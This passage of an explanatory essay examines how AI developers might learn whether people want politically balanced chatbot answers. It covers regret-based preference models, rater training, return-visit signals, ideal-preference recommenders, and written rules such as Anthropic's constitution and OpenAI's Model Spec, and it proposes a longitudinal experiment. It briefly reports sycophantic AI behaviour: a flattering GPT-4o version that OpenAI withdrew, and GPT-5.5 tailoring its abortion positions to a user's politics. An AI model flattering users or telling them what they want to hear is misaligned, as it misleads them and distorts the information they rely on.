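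Simpler methods sometimes did better. In the crash study, small neural networks trained on each person's own judgments were 79% accurate, although they needed 30 examples per person instead of six. One network trained on everyone's judgments reached 77%, because participants mostly agreed. People agreed less about respect, and a shared network did no better than guessing on those judgments. Reflective conversations therefore seem most useful when people disagree and each can give only a few judgments. Both conditions could well apply to how much balance people want, but neither study covered political information.

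It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from reflection. Only one of the nine people in the crash study reconsidered her initial judgments, compared with seven of the 21 in the apple study, yet the improvement in the crash study was at least as large. The conversations may have helped people explain views they already held, or just given the language model more text to work with.

A harder problem is that participants gave the judgments used to test the system straight after talking to it. Several said that its suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. If so, the suggestions could have influenced both the predictions and the answers used to check them. Asking people about their preferences can help to form them, as Kanwal and Tran point out. A chatbot might make a reader want balance by asking whether she has considered the other side, or make her want the opposite by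 asking whether she is tired of hearing from her opponents. Asking her again a few days later, without the chatbot, would show whether her answer lasts.

### Treating choices as signs of regret

Developers can also interpret the same choices differently. They usually assume that a person comparing two clips of an AI's behaviour prefers the one in which the AI earned more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that the person prefers the one with less regret, a technical term for how far the AI's decisions fell short of the best ones available.

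In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has suffered less damage so far, but most people would say that the second was driven better. If the outcome of each action is certain, the formula is

regret = best total possible at the start − (reward so far + best total still possible at the end)

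The probability of choosing A over B is then the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, with d = regret(B) − regret(A).

Suppose a reader could gain at most 6 from a conversation about the tax. An agreeable opening gives her 3 immediately but leaves only 1 to gain later. A balanced opening gives her 1 immediately and leaves 5. If people choose by reward so far, the difference of 2 means 88% will choose the agreeable opening. If they choose by regret, the agreeable opening has a regret of 6 − (3 + 1) = 2 and the balanced one 6 − (1 + 5) = 0, so 88% will choose the balanced one.

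Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a grid-world task and found that the regret model predicted them better and led to behaviour that suited people better. But if the reader picks the agreeable opening because she enjoys it, a developer who assumes that she is minimising regret will conclude that it was best for her in the long run, and so mistake a momentary preference for a reflective one. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. This is less true of people without expertise, and few readers are experts on tax.

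The new interpretation also makes no difference to most chatbot data. If a rater compares two complete answers to the same message and the conversation ends there, the rater has no later steps to consider, so both models make the same prediction. The interpretation can matter for unfinished work, such as partly completed reasoning, where a rater has to imagine how the rest will go. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to such reasoning. It reports consistent improvements on mathematics problems and general preference datasets, but does not test balance on political questions.

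Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how raters judge instead. They showed some people the calculated reward or regret of each option, trained others to judge by one of these measures, and only reworded the question for a third group. The first two methods worked well, but developers could not use the first in practice because it requires knowing the correct rewards in advance. On a new task, one of the two trained groups no longer followed the measure it had been taught, perhaps because the raters were tired. Rewording the question helped only for some measures and settings.

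These experiments used simple driving tasks. For political questions, a developer could train raters to consider how they will judge an answer in a month. But a rater who has learned that balanced answers are better in the long run may just be repeating what the developer taught her.

Raters can also adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Lauren Treiman and others in which people who believed an AI would learn from them sometimes set aside their own judgment to teach it a norm. This could make preference data more balanced than what the raters themselves read. But the data would then record how people think an AI should treat everyone, which may differ from what they want for themselves.

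### Learning from return visits and ideals

People's later behaviour may show what they value even when their immediate behaviour is misleading. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) warns that training a recommender on what people consume might not make them better off, and mentions work on this problem by Agarwal and colleagues, who propose using the timing of return visits. Their method assumes that a tempting but worthless article may bring someone back within hours, while a valuable one keeps her more likely to return for much longer.

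Agarwal and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew what each simulated user valued. Real people can also keep returning for a long time out of habit, and users returned more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. The method would need a test in which people who keep returning say, some weeks later, whether they are glad they did.

Another approach is to ask people about their ideals and train a recommender to predict them. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They used the answers to train two sets of models. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. A recommender then picked one of the remaining ten for each person,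 based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences, or at random.

The table compares the first two groups, using the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models favoured different articles. The scores run from 1 to 7, except in the first row.

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
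| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had declined it, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. Participants also said they would pay 19% more for the recommender based on ideals, which a company that counted only clicks would have dropped.

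Khambatta and colleagues illustrate their results with a hypothetical person who ideally wants even-handed political reporting but is drawn to sensational opinion pieces. They didn't test balance separately. From the actual recommendations, they contrast personal finance tips, which suited people's ideals, with a celebrity-style paternity scandal, which suited their actual preferences.

Someone who wants to seem responsible might say both that she would ideally read about finance and that doing so was time well spent, so agreement between the two answers would not show that she had benefited. The experiment also measured whether people intended to use the service again, not whether they did. The more one-sided feed that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' stated preferences suggests that people's ideals don't necessarily include hearing from opponents. But the study asked only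 what users wanted to see, and asking what they would ideally read might have given a different result.

### Writing balance into the rules

A company can also decide that its model should be balanced. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it wants Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions, keep its opinions to itself unless asked, and present several perspectives where people disagree about the evidence or the morality. It also wants Claude to be able to make the best case for most views on request. Anthropic includes these aims in the standing instructions for its own apps. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match a written list of character traits, so this part of the training doesn't depend on whether users liked the answer.

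*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude. It defines helpfulness as caring about people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than pleasing them. This is close to serving what people want on reflection, but Claude has to work out what those interests are. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and has Claude use it to write training examples.

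OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the 2025 version, models should not steer people by leaving out important perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. If someone asks about taxation, the model should give the pros and cons without taking a side. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, which means that users can override it. Balance is therefore the default, but someone who wants only the case for a tax can ask for it. Many people will probably keep the default without thinking about it, as employees did with their savings plans.

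These rules are the only approach here that developers have tested directly on political questions. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for persuasive essays supporting each party's healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both answers were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. It also checked whether each answer acknowledged the other side.

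| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledged the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

A model can score highly on even-handedness without giving any single reader balanced information. If it writes equally good one-sided essays for a Democrat and a Republican, it has treated them fairly, though each has read only their own side. That may be the right response to a request for a persuasive essay, but a score of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the answers were balanced in the sense most readers would expect.

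The test covered mainly American politics and only the first answer in a conversation, and these models are now more than a year old. Using an AI grader could also hide disagreement about what counts as fair. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, while agreement in a similar test with human graders was 85%.

OpenAI built its own test in 2025. According to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, it has about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic that differ in political slant. The test checks whether ChatGPT acts as though it has political opinions, amplifies the user's emotional language or covers only one side. The article criticises OpenAI for never defining "bias". OpenAI also uses a grader model to check whether its models comply with the Model Spec more generally. In February 2025, OpenAI reported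 that compliance had improved significantly since May 2024, though changes to the rules may explain part of this.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In Timoneda's 2026 audit, GPT-5.5 still gave strong liberals and strong conservatives different positions on abortion when they pressed it for an answer.

The more basic objection is that developers' judgment replaces users', because someone at the company has to decide which questions are open to dispute and which views deserve space. Yuval Shany objects that Anthropic addresses its constitution mainly to Claude and gives too little attention to the people it affects (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Governments can also influence these decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".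 A July 2025 executive order demanded ideological neutrality from AI systems that the federal government buys.

But training on clicks or ratings also involves a judgment about what should count, as ranking a news feed does, and that judgment is usually less visible than a published rule, which people can read and argue with. The rule may also be close to what many users want, since both Democrats and Republicans in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study rated neutral answers highly. Neither company's test can show this, because neither asks users whether they would later endorse the answers.

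### A test that follows the same people

A better experiment would track what the same people say they want, what they choose, and what they think of that choice weeks later. Researchers could recruit voters two months before a referendum on a local tax and ask a random half whether they want a chatbot to support their view or give both sides. They would ask the other half only at the end, because answering the question could influence people's choices.

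Everyone would then ask a chatbot their own questions about the tax. For each question, they would see two unlabeled answers, one supporting their view and one balanced, and choose the one they preferred. The two answers would need to be equally long, warm and accurate. Participants would know that their choices affected which chatbot they used for the following week, so they would have a reason to choose the answer they really wanted. Mixing in questions about other subjects would make it harder for them to guess the purpose of the study.

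Four weeks later, but still before the vote, participants would judge the same pairs again without being reminded of their first choices. Before doing so, a random half would read a summary of the main facts and arguments that both campaigns had accepted as fair. Comparing the two halves would show whether the new information or only the passing of time had changed people's minds.

| Stated wish | First choice | Later judgment | Likely explanation |
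|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Agreeing | Balanced | The first choice was a momentary preference |
| Both sides | Agreeing | Agreeing | She likes balance in principle but not in practice, or thinks the agreeing answer is balanced |
| Both sides | Balanced | Balanced | An ordinary rating already records what she wants |
| Own side | Agreeing | Agreeing | She doesn't want balance on this question |

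Asking participants which answer was fairer would help distinguish between the two explanations in the second row. Developers would have good reason to collect judgments later if most people fell into the first row, but the delay would add little if most fell into the third.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 15% of people switch from the agreeing answer to the balanced one, and 10% switch the other way. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 780 people in each group to finish the study. More than half of Levy's participants skipped the second survey, so recruiting at least 1,600 per group would be sensible.

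Even a net change of five percentage points may justify the trouble, because training can magnify it. In the previous section's example, a model trained on a 55% preference for agreement agreed 98% of the time. If people's later judgments were evenly split, the same model trained on them would agree only half the time.

The researchers could check this by training a separate chatbot on each set of judgments and randomly assigning new people to use one of the chatbots for a month. Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison for shopping, where people could see whether they had bought the right television. New users asking about the tax would instead have to judge for themselves whether the chatbot had informed them well, ideally after reading the strongest arguments it had left out.
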